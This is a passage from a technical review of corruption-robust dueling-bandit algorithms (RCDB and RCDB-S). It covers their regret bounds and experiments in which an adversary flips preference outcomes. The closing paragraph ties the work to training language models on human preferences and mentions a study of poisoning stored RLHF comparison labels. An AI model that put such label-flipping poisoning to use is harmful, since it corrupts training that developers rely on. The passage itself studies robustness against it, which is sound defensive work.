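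The first term favours pairs of good actions, and the second favours pairs whose difference is still uncertain, since comparing an action with itself gives the learner no information. As the uncertainty falls, both choices move towards the best action. The regret of a round is at most 2β u(a − b), and the rest of the proof follows that of CW-OFUL.

If the learner knows C, regret is at most of order

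(d√T + dC)/κ.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, including the factor 1/κ, for a σ that has slope κ everywhere in the relevant range. To get the factor 1/κ, they stretch the action vectors beyond the maximum length the model allows, but stretching θ instead gives the same result. The corruption part of the proof adapts the construction by Bogunovic and colleagues in which the attacker hides the only good action, here by making every comparison with it look like a coin toss. When C is unknown, the learner again has to use a fixed guess.

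The factor 1/κ can be large. For the logistic curve, 1/κ is 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), where B bounds the length of θ. This is about 9.5 at B = 1 and 57 at B = 2. But when both actions are nearly the best, their difference is small and the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, uses a lower bound on the slope for each comparison instead of the worst case, which gives regret of order

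dB^(3/2)√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The first term no longer contains 1/κ, but the corruption term still does because a strong adversary can use its flips on pairs where the slope is small.

Di and colleagues leave the third term of the RCDB-S bound out of their abstract, but it matters at moderate horizons. With B = 2, T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, the three terms are about 28,000, 113,000 and 1.3 million, while the whole RCDB bound is about 620,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the RCDB-S bound is smaller only after about 6.6 million rounds.

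### Experiments with flipped preferences

Di and colleagues tested RCDB in five dimensions with 32 fixed actions, the logistic curve and a θ of length 2. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, of which the attacker could flip 45, and the results are averages over ten runs. The attacker used one of four methods:

- It flipped the first 45 results.
- It flipped results at random until it had used up its budget.
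- It flipped only results in which the better action had won, so that it wasted nothing on honest upsets.
- It chose one inferior action and made it win all its comparisons until the budget ran out.

RCDB had lower regret than three existing dueling algorithms under all four attacks. One of the three algorithms, MaxPairUCB, uses the same choice rule without the weights, so its higher regret is good evidence that the weights help. Di and colleagues gave the existing algorithms some advantage by tuning their parameters separately for each attack, but RCDB had a different advantage because its parameters were set from the true number of flips.

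In a second experiment, the attacker flipped the first C results, with C between 20 and 200. Regret grew linearly with C, and RCDB again had the lowest regret. As in the experiment with CW-OFUL, linear growth over a fixed number of rounds is not evidence of an additive bound. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because the bound at 45 flips is about 25,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while regret can be at most 16,000.

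Di and colleagues motivate their work with language models, which developers train on human judgements of which of two answers is better. But their experiments use only synthetic data, and their regret bound assumes that the learner chooses which pairs to compare. Developers often train on a stored set of comparisons instead. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies how an attacker can steer such training by flipping a few of the stored labels.
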